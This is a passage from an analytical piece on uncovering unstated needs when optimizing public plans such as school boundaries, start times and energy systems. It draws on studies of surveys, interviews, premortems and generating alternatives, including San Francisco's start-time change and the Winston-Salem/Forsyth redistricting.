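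The list also needs people who rarely answer surveys. When Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools, a North Carolina district with more than 50,000 pupils, was consulting on new school boundaries, it noticed that schools in the south and east had taken part less than others and appealed for participants from them. Guan, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* that more than half of the answers to the district's survey came from White respondents, although White, Black and Hispanic pupils each make up about a third of enrolment. The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups.

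Reweighting survey answers can correct a percentage, but it can't reveal a need that nobody mentioned. If a need affects one family in 200 and 60 families from a neighbourhood answer, there is a 74% chance that none of them has it, in which case counting each answer twice won't help. An interviewer who visits the bus depot at shift change, or a nursery at pickup time, may help more than sending out another thousand questionnaires.

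### Choosing a format

A survey is cheap to send to thousands of people, but its designers must think of most of the possible answers in advance. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues use the term "preference language" for the form in which people have to state their needs, such as a ranked list of schools or a set of scores. After interviewing 27 parents and people who help parents enrol in two neighbouring US districts, they concluded that a language structured enough for large numbers of people can't cover every need. It also leaves people to translate complicated and often vague needs into ranks or scores, which is hardest for parents with the least time and information.

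The table compares a survey with four other formats. In a premortem, people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why.

| Format | Designers don't know of the condition | Too obvious to mention | Stated but not encoded | In the model without effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Only through open comments | Rarely | No | No |
| Public meeting | Yes, for those who attend | Sometimes, when one objection prompts another | Only if someone checks old minutes | May reveal a symptom |
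| Interview | Yes | Yes, if it goes through a real day | Yes, if it asks about earlier requests | May reveal a symptom |
| Workshop | Yes, especially conditions that link several jobs | Yes, when people compare routines | Yes, if the modellers attend | Only if someone can rerun the model |
| Premortem | Yes, if someone present knows of it | Yes, probably its main strength | Yes, if staff recall past warnings | Possibly, if the modellers take part |

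These ratings follow from how each format works. Some studies have compared a few of the formats, but none seems to have tried all five on the same plan and counted what each found. Software engineers face a similar problem when they work out what a new system must do. Davis, Dieste and colleagues reviewed experiments on ways of doing this in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006) and found that interviews, particularly structured ones, were among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse.

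Groups have some advantages over interviews. Guest, Namey and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 350 African American men in Durham, North Carolina, to individual interviews or focus groups about health. The interviews drew a wider range of items from each person, but some sensitive topics came up only in the groups. A parent who relies on a ten-year-old to mind a younger child might likewise admit it only after another parent does. The study was about health, so it is only indirect evidence about school timetables.

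The psychologist Gary Klein described the premortem in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The facilitator tells people who know the plan that it has failed, and gives them a few minutes to write down the reasons on their own. Each person then reads out one reason at a time until the lists run out. For a new bus schedule, the prompt might be "It is 15 October and the district has gone back to the old timetable. What happened in the first week?" A premortem makes it easier to criticize a colleague's plan, because everyone starts from the premise that it failed. It also brings out conditions that people find too obvious to mention in a survey, such as that young children shouldn't have to wait for a bus in the dark.

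The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as showing that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. In the experiment, people gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for an outcome they took as certain than for one that was only possible, but the researchers didn't test whether the reasons were right. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) found that a premortem reduced people's confidence in a plan for a flu outbreak more than other ways of criticizing it. This is useful against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that premortems find more real problems. A premortem takes about an hour, so it is still worth running, provided somebody then checks whether each imagined cause could really happen.

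### Asking about last Tuesday

To find a constraint, an interviewer has to ask about a particular day. "Tell me about last Tuesday, from when the first person got up to when the last child got home" brings out details such as the shift that starts at 7:00, the neighbour who drives on Tuesdays and the inhaler that stays at the nurse's office. The interviewer can then change one fact, such as school ending at 1:55, and ask who would have to do something differently. A question like "How important is a short bus ride to you?" doesn't find constraints because it produces a score, which can only become a weight in the objective.

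It also helps to ask about days when the routine broke down, such as a snow day or the week the aide was ill, because people notice what they depend on when it is missing. Asking staff "Who else relies on you being there at that time?" leads to people who are not yet on the list, and asking "Have you told the district about this before?" turns up recorded requests that nobody acted on.

Most people can describe a recent day without help, so the interviewer can ask a family to do that and then translate their account into constraints. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people dividing up tasks struggled to put numbers on their preferences and fell back on error-prone shortcuts.

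### Writing each need as a test

A modeller can use an answer only if it is specific enough to test a plan against. The examples below are invented.

| What the person said | Condition | Test |
|---|---|---|
| "The little ones would be out before we open." | Elm School doesn't end before its after-school programme opens. | Compare the two times. |
| "I can't be at both crossings." | Oak and Ash start at least 25 minutes apart. | Subtract one start time from the other. |
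| "We're always late because of the lift." | The route allows six minutes for each wheelchair. | Check the scheduled time at each stop. |

Each entry should keep the person's own words, since a modeller may misread the condition. It should also record the number of people affected and what happens if the plan breaks the condition. The person should read the condition and confirm it. Whether to make it a hard constraint or a penalty is a separate decision.

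The current timetable is a good check on the list. If it fails one of the tests, either the interviewer wrote the condition down wrongly or people have been putting up with the problem, and a second conversation with them will show which. A timetable made deliberately bad in the one respect a test covers should fail that test. If it passes, the test doesn't measure what the person meant.

Many needs that people describe to interviewers never reach the modeller. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a study of projects that involved stakeholders, a team member said that colleagues specializing in human-computer interaction had talked to participants a lot, but added, "I hardly got to talk to them at all." As a simple safeguard, the modeller can write next to each recorded need where it appears in the model or why it doesn't.

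### WeBuildAI: stakeholders who built their own models

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, picks an organization to receive it, and finds a volunteer to drive it there. Its dispatchers matched donations to recipients by hand, each handling more than 100 on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organizations received 70% of the donations. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with the people involved to design software that would recommend recipients.

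The researchers began with factors that stakeholders had mentioned in an earlier study, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*. They kept those that came up most often and had reliable data, such as the distance from the donor, the local poverty rate and the time since the last donation. The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organizations. Each compared pairs of possible recipients and chose which should get the donation, and software learned a weight for each factor from these choices. Participants could also set the weights by hand, test them on new pairs and choose whichever model, learned or hand-set, represented them better.

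For each donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m options, a voter's first choice gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a scores 2 + 0 = 2, b scores 1 + 2 = 3 and c scores 0 + 1 = 1, so b wins. The software shows the dispatcher the scores, each stakeholder group's average ranking and what makes each option stand out, and the dispatcher makes the decision.

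When run on past donations, the software distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants were confident that their models represented their beliefs, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how the organization's managers made decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which describes early work on the project, reports that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that the models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

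These are good results for a method of weighing known goals, but the method would find few unstated constraints. People could weight only the factors on the list, and choosing factors by how often people mention them removes the rare condition that matters a great deal to one organization. Stakeholders in the earlier study also thought it was important how fast an organization could hand out food. Lee and colleagues describe their final factors as covering transport, need and the timing of donations, which leaves out the speed of distribution.

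Voting can also override a constraint that only one model accounts for. Suppose ten models rank three pantries, with two points for first place and one for second. Nine put pantry X first, and the tenth puts it last because its loading door is locked after five, which makes the delivery impossible. X still wins with 18 points, and no rival can get more than 11. An option that fails a condition like this has to be removed before voting starts.

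Participation was also narrow. Eight of the 23 dropped out after the early sessions, and all but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food had no models of their own, so pantry staff spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that the organization did not have clients' contact details, for privacy reasons, and that clients knew little about how the service worked. But pantry staff may not know, as a client would, whether that client can carry a heavy box home on the bus. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* adds that models of this kind capture people's values only at one moment.

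### Redrawing school boundaries in Winston-Salem/Forsyth County

The school boundary project in Winston-Salem/Forsyth shows more clearly how people's answers do or don't get into an optimizer. In October 2023, the district won a federal grant to make its schools more socioeconomically mixed and its transport more efficient. It had not meaningfully updated its boundaries for about 30 years. Guan and colleagues, a team of university researchers and district staff, built an optimizer that redraws the boundaries of 67 schools together.

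The optimizer assigns each of about 1,500 small areas to an elementary, a middle and a high school. It minimizes a weighted sum of driving distance, socioeconomic imbalance, irregular boundaries and feeder splits, where pupils from one school go on to different schools at the next level. Hard constraints limit how much further anyone has to travel, keep enrolment within each school's capacity and stop areas from becoming detached from their school's zone.

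More than 10,000 people took part in the first consultation, between April and December 2024. Over 8,400 of them answered a survey in which they ranked six considerations for deciding which school a pupil should attend. They most often ranked the school's academic grade first, and respondents from many schools also ranked special programmes and activities highly. The team left both out of the model because the district can change what a school offers, and a map that treated these qualities as fixed could be unfair. It also left out safety, a common theme in open comments, partly because earlier research had found that people sometimes use the word to express racial preferences.

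The team had a point in each case, but "safety" could also mean a junction that a seven-year-old can't cross, and dropping the whole theme discards that concern too. Asking "What are you worried would happen, and where?" would have separated specific hazards like this one from the concerns the team had reason to drop.

Guan and colleagues turned three of the other considerations into weighted goals: being close to home, diversity, and staying with the same classmates. Each school's weight for a goal was the share of its respondents who ranked that goal first of the three, adjusted for race. They then ran the model again with equal weights and found almost no difference. Average driving distance for elementary pupils, for example, was 2.12 miles in both runs. Schools that gave a goal more weight did not make significantly more progress on it. One likely reason is that the schools that most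 wanted integration were clustered in the city centre, where limits on travel left few ways to achieve it. Guan and colleagues caution that the weights could matter more under other constraints. In these runs, though, thousands of people's rankings had hardly any effect, and this became clear only when the model was run again with equal weights.

After seeing early maps, a member of the district's team asked whether the district could still improve travel and integration without increasing feeder splits. The objective already penalized splits, but in the published run with survey weights, the number of elementary-level splits rose from 59 to 65. The team added a hard constraint against any increase and applied it to two of the three maps it later released. Discussions with the district also led to a constraint that stops schools from becoming more segregated, apart from small changes near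 the district average. Staff also noticed that the measure of disadvantage missed rural areas with many low-income White pupils. Correcting this raised the share of pupils classed as disadvantaged from about 40% to about 50%.

About 13 years before the project, the district had divided itself into just under 800 areas that followed neighbourhoods and other social ties. The steering committee did not want to build a new map from these old areas, so the team cut them up and merged the fragments into new ones. This riskier choice gave the optimizer more freedom but discarded some of the local knowledge in the old areas.

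In February 2025 the district published three draft maps. WS/FCS had received more than 2,700 comments through its website by the time it announced the first revisions. The table pairs some of these comments with the closest feature of the model.

| Problem | Revision | Closest feature of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Much longer drives from parts of Clemmons | Returned those parts to their previous schools | A limit on the increase relative to the old drive |
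| A neighbourhood in Kernersville split in two | Repaired the split | Compact and connected zones |
| Two elementary schools with new locations | Shortened drives for families near the new sites | Driving distance to each school |
| Too little room for magnet and choice pupils at Reynolds High | Returned an area to Parkland High | A capacity limit that counts only pupils zoned to the school |

The long drives were foreseeable. In the published runs, a pupil's drive could double, which is a much more serious change for someone who lives six miles from school than for someone who lives a mile away. Guan and colleagues had described an additional limit in miles for this reason, but did not explicitly include it in the model. The old neighbourhood areas might have prevented damage like the split in Kernersville, although the district doesn't say what caused the split.

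By June 2025 the district had combined the drafts into one map. Frank Pantano, the project's co-lead, said the district had listened and was "scaling back the scope of the changes" (Clemmons Courier, *WS/FCS hosting second round of feedback sessions for redistricting*, 2025). Public feedback had acted much like a change penalty. The new map moved about 12% of pupils, according to *WS/FCS to seek feedback on revised residential boundary changes next week* (Diaz, 2025). The published run closest to the most cautious of the three drafts would have moved about 17%, and the one closest to the most ambitious about 24%.

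The final map changes the zone of 11.7% of student addresses. In its *Board of Education Wrap-Up*, WS/FCS expects the map to save 1.19 miles per bus route, cut feeder splits by 31% and improve socioeconomic diversity by 5.1%, and reports hearing from more than 18,200 people. Nearly all the reported detail concerns families and school staff. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) studies a website that summarized public feedback for an unnamed district that closely matches this one, and describes most visitors to the site as likely parents. Guan and colleagues describe no separate questions for bus drivers, who will have to operate the new routes.

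The school board approved the plan by 6 votes to 3 in May 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year*). Some members doubted that a district recovering from a financial crisis could carry it out, and Pantano replied that the old boundaries required extra routes and drivers. The new boundaries take effect in 2027–28, a year after the earliest date WS Chronicle had given. The board will have changed considerably by then, since seven new members were due to take office in December 2026 (Diaz, 2026, *Major turnover in store for WS/FCS school board*).

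Pupils in the affected areas may stay at their current school if their families provide the transport (Montgomery, 2026, *WS/FCS boundary notices bring school and transportation decisions for families*). A family without a car may therefore have no real option to stay, even though the district can say that it forces nobody to move. The district set 1 November 2026 as the deadline for choosing, and comparing the choices of families with and without cars would show how many lacked that option.

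### When to stop interviewing

Many interviewers stop at saturation, the point where further interviews add nothing new. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), Guest, Bunce and Johnson used 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria to test how soon this happens. The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 distinct topics, 80 of them in the first six interviews and 100 in the first twelve. Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017) found that nine of their 25 interviews were enough to identify the range of topics, but understanding those topics fully took 16 to 24.

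These figures may give a planner too much confidence. Almost any handful of interviews will bring up childcare as a topic, but perhaps only one family knows about a specific constraint, such as a nursery that opens at 7:30 and employs the only carer trained to look after one particular child. If a share p of a group has a need, and everyone with that need would mention it, the chance that n randomly chosen interviews reveal it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

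| Share of the group with the need | Chance of finding it in 12 interviews | Interviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 14 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 11% | 299 |

A run of interviews that reveals nothing new is weaker evidence than it seems that no constraints remain to be found. If each further interview had a 26% chance of revealing a new constraint, ten in a row would still reveal nothing about one time in 20. Interviewers have to restart the count for each group, because twelve interviews with parents reveal little about what drivers know. For needs that affect one family in a hundred, asking school nurses or social workers who is likely to have them is more efficient than continuing to choose families at random.

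### Estimating how many constraints remain

Ecologists use capture-recapture to count animals. For example, they catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch roughly equals the share of the population they caught the first time.

A district can do the same with two groups that work independently. Suppose group A finds 12 constraints and group B finds 10, with 6 in common. Group A found 6 of group B's 10, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all constraints, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 12 × 10 ÷ 6. Together the groups found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different constraints, so about 4 remain. The estimate is imprecise with numbers this small. An overlap of 5 would give a total of 24, and an overlap of 7 about 17.

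The calculation assumes that every constraint is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose there are 40 constraints, and five are obvious enough that both groups will find them. Group A finds 7 of the other 35, and group B finds 5. If each group finds these by chance, the expected overlap is 35 × (7/35) × (5/35) = 1. Group A then has 12 constraints, group B has 10 and they share 6, as before. The formula again estimates a total of 20, which implies that the groups missed 4 constraints, but they missed 24.

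The obvious constraints cause the error because they increase the overlap without showing how thoroughly either group searched for the rest. If both groups were certain to find k of the six shared constraints, the estimate should apply only to the others, and the estimated total becomes k + (12 − k)(10 − k) ÷ (6 − k).

| Obvious constraints (k) | Estimated total | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
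| 2 | 22 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 24 |

The same two lists could therefore come from a nearly complete search or from one that missed most of what matters. Software teams use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults their reviewers have missed. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (2000) found that these estimates were generally too low and recommended at least four reviewers. If groups share notes or use the same checklist, their lists will overlap too much, which also makes the estimate too low. The estimate may be too high when two groups know very different things, as drivers and parents do, because their lists may overlap too little.

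Before doing the calculation, a district should remove the items any competent planner would have listed and count how many of the rest appear on both groups' lists. If none do, the formula divides by zero and the lists put no upper limit on how many conditions remain unfound. Even a large overlap gives no information about conditions that people recognize only when they see a plan that breaks them, because neither group had any chance of finding those.

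## Showing draft solutions for people to object to

Staff at Netherlands Railways recognized that they wanted variety in their work only when a new schedule removed it. The railway used optimization to build the completely new timetable it introduced in December 2006. The first versions caused unrest because staff found it boring to do more or less the same work every day. They accepted the schedule after the planners changed their approach to take account of this and explained the schedule better, as Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024) recount in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*. Asking staff about a recent workday before the change would probably not have revealed that variety mattered, because their old schedules had plenty of it.

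A person's needs rule out a vast number of possible plans, and people don't think to mention the ones that seem far-fetched. Nobody had proposed 1:15 dismissals in Boston, so parents did not ask the district to avoid them. With a draft plan, planners can ask "What would go wrong if we did this?", which most people find much easier to answer than "What do you need?"

A draft reveals only the conditions it breaks, so people need to see several different drafts. Each has to be quick to produce, because revising a draft to meet one objection may break another condition. People also need to see how each draft would change their own day. The example below is invented.

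| District's summary of the draft | The same draft for one family | What the parents realize |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary schools move by 25 minutes on average | Elm moves from 8:40 to 7:50, with a bus at 7:05 | The parent on nights gets home at 7:15 |
| No elementary school ends after 4:00 | Elm ends at 1:50 | The after-school programme opens at 2:30 |
| Every high school starts after 8:30 | Oak High ends at 3:40 | The older child can't meet the younger one's bus |

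The district can fill in the middle column from enrolment records and the draft timetable. Only the parents can fill in the last one.

### Very different plans at almost the same cost

Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, argued that models of public problems leave out important elements, so the highest-scoring plan is often not the best one. He concluded that planners should use optimization to generate alternatives and provoke ideas rather than to find "the answer".

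Adding more goals to the model doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a district tries to minimize both the number of buses and the number of high schools that start early. Plan X needs 100 buses and plan Y needs 101, and each has two early high schools. Any method that looks for the best trade-offs between the two goals discards Y, because X needs fewer buses and has the same number of early high schools. But if X sends two schools' pupils onto the same dangerous road at the same time and Y doesn't, Y may well be the better plan. Brill argued that the best plan can be one that the model classes as inferior, which a planner who studies only the trade-off curve will miss.

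Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, add that many plans can be nearly equal on everything in the model and still differ drastically in what they decide. Some of these near-optimal alternatives will be much better than others on issues that decision makers have not revealed or do not know about. The researchers' method, which they call Hop, Skip and Jump, looks for plans that are good on the stated goals and as unlike one another as possible. Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981) set out the steps in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*:

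1. Solve the model as usual and record the lowest cost, c*.
2. Choose an acceptable extra cost, a. Every later plan must cost no more than c* + a and must still meet all the original constraints.
3. Among the plans that qualify, find the one that makes the least use of the choices in the plans found so far.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing new turns up or there are enough plans to discuss.

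For start times, let x_k be 1 if a plan gives a particular school a particular time and 0 if it doesn't. If K is the set of all school-and-time pairs in earlier plans, the third step is to

minimize Σ x_k over all k in K, subject to cost ≤ c* + a and the original constraints.

In the three-school district from earlier, four plans each needed ten buses. Suppose the district first shows people plan 1, which starts A at 8:30, B at 7:30 and C at 9:30. Plans 2 and 3 each share one of those times and plan 4 shares none, so the district follows the method and shows plan 4 next. Teachers at B who leave their children at a nursery that opens at 7:30 would object to plan 1 and see that plan 4, which keeps B at 8:30, solves their problem. Showing them plans 1 and 3 would be less useful, because both start B at 7:30.

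If the objective also includes a penalty of w for each school-hour moved, plan 4 scores 2w worse than plan 1 and qualifies only if the district allows a loss of at least 2w. So a district has to decide how much disruption its drafts may cause as well as how much they may cost. Otherwise the search for plans that differ from each other will move schools far from their current times, and people will spend the meeting objecting to drafts that nobody would adopt.

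Drafts chosen to differ from one another also reveal more problems than random ones. Suppose that one of three possible times is unworkable for a school and that near-optimal plans use each time equally often. One random draft has a one-in-three chance of revealing the problem, and three have a 70% chance. Three drafts that each give the school a different time are certain to include the unworkable one. Both methods can still miss rarer problems. If a harmful combination occurs in only one near-optimal plan in 50, five random drafts have about a 10% chance of including it. Drafts chosen to differ may do no better, because the software has no information about which differences matter.

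Chang and colleagues tried the method on a wastewater system, allowing plans that cost 5% or 10% more than the cheapest. They also tested a simpler method that keeps the cost limit and pushes the plan towards a randomly chosen set of decisions, which they valued for its unexpected solutions. Brill and colleagues applied Hop, Skip and Jump to a regional commission's land-use problem and got very different land-use patterns that performed well on the modelled goals. These results show that software can find such plans, but not that people use them to discover what a model has missed.

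### Putting the alternatives in front of people

Researchers kept generating alternatives for decades but rarely showed them to anyone who would have to live with one. In *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) showed alternatives to residents of Longyearbyen, an Arctic settlement on Svalbard that is moving away from coal. They computed 56,050 workable energy systems for the town and took them on a computer to its shops, cafés, library and university centre. Over five days in March 2024, 126 residents, about 5% of the population, each designed a system.

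Participants used five sliders to set spending on wind, solar, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. Each move reset the range of the other sliders, so nobody could choose a system that failed to supply the town or that cost more than 125% above the cheapest. The screen showed the effect on emissions, prices, land use and other measures.

The cheapest design had almost no solar power or hydrogen storage, but most participants moved well away from it and spent considerable sums on both. The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest, although the median participant said afterwards that they would accept only 15% more. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that participants found a system's total cost hard to grasp, and that residents of a heavily subsidized town may not have expected to pay it. A district that shows the cost of each draft only as a percentage of its bus budget could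 have the same problem. Residents would find it easier to judge a cost stated as "two fewer teachers at your school," provided that is true.

Participants also wanted options that the exercise didn't offer. They asked for coal, nuclear and geothermal power, and some wanted the town to use less energy. The researchers had deliberately left out coal, which conflicts with Norway's climate targets, and nuclear power, which is too large for the town. They thought lower consumption would be an interesting addition. Participants made these requests in conversation and written comments, because the sliders covered only the options already included. A tool for exploring drafts therefore needs a comment box and someone to read the comments.

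The study did not compare the sliders with a simpler format. Vågerö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Swiss electricity in which interactive tools did not necessarily give people more insight than a fixed display of a few scenarios. Everyone in Longyearbyen also started from the same arbitrary design, which may have influenced the designs they chose. Four printed timetables, each with a page for every school, may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a district that can't build an interface.

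Lombardi and Pfenninger (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs*, use people's reactions to steer the search. ("MGA" stands for modelling to generate alternatives.) People choose favourites from a first batch of plans. The software then identifies where each favourite differs from the average plan by more than 15%, and searches for more plans with those features. Nobody has to explain a choice, which could help people who know that they prefer a plan but not why. However, the software may search for features that weren't the reason for the choice. If parents like a draft because their two children's school hours fit together, and it also happens to have early starts, the software may look for more plans with early starts.

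In a test on Portugal's energy system, the second batch contained more plans that matched the preferences. But Lombardi and Pfenninger had made up the five preferences, such as low dependence on imports, and calculated from the model how well each plan met them. Preferences simulated this way can't involve anything the model leaves out, so the test provides no evidence about finding unstated constraints.

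### San Francisco's new start times

The main example of this approach in a school district is San Francisco's change of start times in 2021. In 2019 California became the first state to set minimum start times, 8:00 for middle schools and 8:30 for high schools, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. In December 2020 its chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue, who had worked on Boston's plan. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, by Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin, describes what they built.

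According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, the team looked for timetables that were "good enough" and would not far exceed the bus budget. It replaced Boston's detailed estimate of bus costs with a much simpler approximation. Producing an optimized timetable then took tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. An approximation can be as simple as the one in Drossman and colleagues' ten-school example, which counts only the students who start at the busiest time. Such approximations are less accurate, so a district that explores plans this way should work out full bus routes for the plans it shortlists.

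The team generated a few thousand good timetables and made them searchable through a Google spreadsheet. Officials ticked boxes for the constraints they wanted, and the spreadsheet returned the best timetables that met them. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) adds that users could see how each choice affected transport costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines. Boston's published comparison of scenarios had left out disruption.

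By April 2021 San Francisco had new start times for all 133 of its schools, and they took effect that August. Before the pandemic the schools had started at as many as 18 different times, but now each started at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport, though some of that saving probably came from moving to three start times.

In the final timetable, many neighbouring elementary schools also finish at the same time in the afternoon so that their teachers can train together. This conflicts with sharing buses between schools, so officials had to find out how far they could align finish times and still share buses. The spreadsheet was meant to bring out conditions like this one, although the published accounts don't establish whether officials thought of it before or after they saw any drafts. Redrawing the city's school zones later gave clearer examples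 of conditions that emerged from drafts.

The three slots also prevented changes as large as Boston's most extreme ones. In Drossman and colleagues' ten schools, the old start times ran from 8:00 to 9:30, so none could move by more than an hour and 40 minutes. Two of Boston's schools faced a move of two and a quarter hours. But San Francisco still had some early dismissals. State law kept middle and high schools out of the 7:50 slot, so it went mostly to elementary schools. A six-hour day that starts at 7:50 ends at 1:50, five minutes earlier than the 1:55 dismissals that civil rights groups had objected to in Boston.

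### Why waiting matters more than computing

Delarue, Lian and Martin think speed mattered more for what it let officials do alone than for its own sake. An earlier abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which policymakers know the objectives and constraints but can't solve the problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know the policy. Each group needs the other's results before it can make progress.

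The paper includes a simple mathematical model of this relationship. Teams that each know something the other needs slow each other down, and in the model, reducing this dependence helps more than making either team more productive. The practical advice is to invest in better interactive tools before faster algorithms.

Suppose officials need two days to study a draft and decide what to change. They send their request to the researchers, who are busy and take five days to reply, though the computer needs only 30 minutes. Each round takes a week, so the two groups complete 12 rounds in 12 weeks. An algorithm that runs in 30 seconds would save half an hour a week and add no rounds. If officials can run the software themselves, they avoid the five-day wait and have time for 42 rounds in the same 12 weeks.

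This matters because each round is another chance to notice an unstated constraint. An official who has to wait a week for an answer will ask only the questions that seem important, and may never ask the idle one that reveals a problem. But the two kinds of improvement are harder to separate in practice than in the example. Officials would probably not have experimented much with a spreadsheet that took half an hour to respond, so San Francisco needed the faster algorithm to make the tool usable.

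The argument also assumes that whoever uses the tool has the missing knowledge. Letting officials use it without researchers doesn't involve families. The officials can quickly find a timetable that meets every constraint they know about, but they may not know that a parent works nights.

Accounts differ on whether families used San Francisco's timetabling tools themselves. Drossman and colleagues list principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators among the people who used them to explore timetables. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* and UVA Darden both describe tools for policymakers, and INFORMS refers to district leaders. Most likely, officials operated the spreadsheet and parents' views reached it mainly through them. If so, San Francisco is good evidence that drafts help officials work out what they want, but much weaker evidence that drafts help families reveal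 what officials don't know.

### What the 2022 survey measured

About a year after the change, the district surveyed elementary school parents and staff. INFORMS describes "a survey of nearly 28,000" people in which a majority approved, and the abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* gives the number as about 27,000. A reader could easily take these figures as the number of people who answered. Patel's student poster *Surprise?*, which analyses a survey on San Francisco's new times, reports 6,304 responses, 531 of which left the satisfaction question blank.

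The larger figures are probably the numbers of people invited, in which case about 23% responded. That fits Patel's finding that response rates were below 10% at one group of schools and ranged from 10% to almost 50% at the rest. A bare majority of the 5,773 people who answered the question would be about 2,900, or roughly one in ten of those invited. Many of the others gave no opinion, so we can't assume they disapproved.

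Respondents rated their satisfaction with the new start and end times from 1 ("very unsatisfied") to 5 ("very satisfied"). The average was 3.26, slightly above neutral. Satisfaction differed greatly depending on whether parents got the time they wanted.

| Group | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parents who got their first choice of time | 4.09 |
| Parents who got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents who got their third choice | 1.84 |
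| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 2.90 |
| African American | 2.98 |
| Filipino | 3.14 |
| White | 3.24 |
| Two or more races | 3.25 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| Pacific Islander | 3.68 |

If everyone fell into one of the first three groups, these averages and the overall average of 3.26 imply that between 39% and 63% of people got their first choice. Assigning schools to the three slots at random would have given about a third of people their first choice. So the timetable probably matched parents' wishes better than chance, but a large minority, and perhaps a majority, got a time they liked less.

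Patel also found many very unsatisfied parents among those who got their first choice. They would be good people to interview, since something other than the start time must have gone wrong for them. It could be a sibling's school, a bus or a gap in childcare, none of which shows up in a rating.

Reweighting the answers to match the district's pupils by race, ethnicity, language status, special education or school changed the average by at most 0.04. This suggests that uneven response rates across those groups had little effect, but reweighting can't correct for differences within them, such as between parents who had time to answer and parents who didn't. Unhappy parents may even have been more likely to answer, since satisfaction was slightly lower at schools where more people responded.

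The poster estimates that moving a school's start later reduced satisfaction by 0.031 points per minute, or about 1.5 points for a 50-minute move. This is surprising for a reform meant to provide later starts, though the survey covered elementary families and the sleep argument concerns teenagers. The estimate deserves caution because everyone at a school experienced the same change, which makes its effect hard to separate from everything else about the school.

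The timing of the survey favoured the new timetable. By 2022 parents had already gone through k, the one-off disruption of moving to a new time, and some who could not manage it may have left. The survey therefore measured how people liked their new routine but missed the disruption of switching, which the Boston protests were largely about.

### Other reasons San Francisco may have succeeded

San Francisco's timetable survived and Boston's did not, but the two cities differed in more than their software. Boston's district chose to change its start times, so opponents could demand that it stop. San Francisco's district had to comply with a law, so opponents of any one timetable still faced some other change. *A Simple Change That Could Improve the Lives of Millions* (Ziporyn, 2026), an opinion piece by an advocate of later starts, counts San Francisco among several large Californian districts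 that found workable and sometimes cheaper timetables under the law. If districts without such software also managed this, the law may explain much of why San Francisco's change lasted.

San Francisco spent less on buses after complying with the law, and the optimizer probably accounts for some of the savings. The law does not explain them as easily, since later starts can disrupt family schedules and cost districts money, as Sanganeria (2026) notes in *Do later school start times help California students?*

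The pandemic also helped. The city's schools were online in 2020–21 and planned to reopen in autumn 2021, which Delarue called "an opportunity to start with a clean slate". After a year's closure, most of the carpools, shifts and after-school places that depended on a school's old hours have lapsed, and families have to rebuild them whatever the new hours are. The burden of moving, k, was therefore much lower than in an ordinary year. A district that copies San Francisco's method without a closure would probably meet more resistance.

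Finally, nearly all the evidence comes from people connected with the project. Delarue, Lian and Martin designed the tools and reported the results, and Patel's poster names Delarue's team as the district's collaborators. They have been open about Boston's failure, and the timetable and its savings are on record. But the claim that interactive tools caused the success rests on comparing two cities that differed in law, timing and circumstances. A district could produce better evidence with little effort by logging each new constraint with its date, the person who raised it and the draft that prompted it. The log would show which constraints officials brought with them and which they discovered.

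### Zones drawn by tightening and loosening limits

San Francisco's work on elementary school zones comes closer to such a record. The policy the school board approved in 2020 divided the city into zones but did not specify their boundaries. *Optimization Meets Participation* (Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer) observes that this postponed the difficult debates, since trade-offs become contentious when people see a particular map. Leaving out the boundaries also meant that families could not check before the vote how the policy would affect them.

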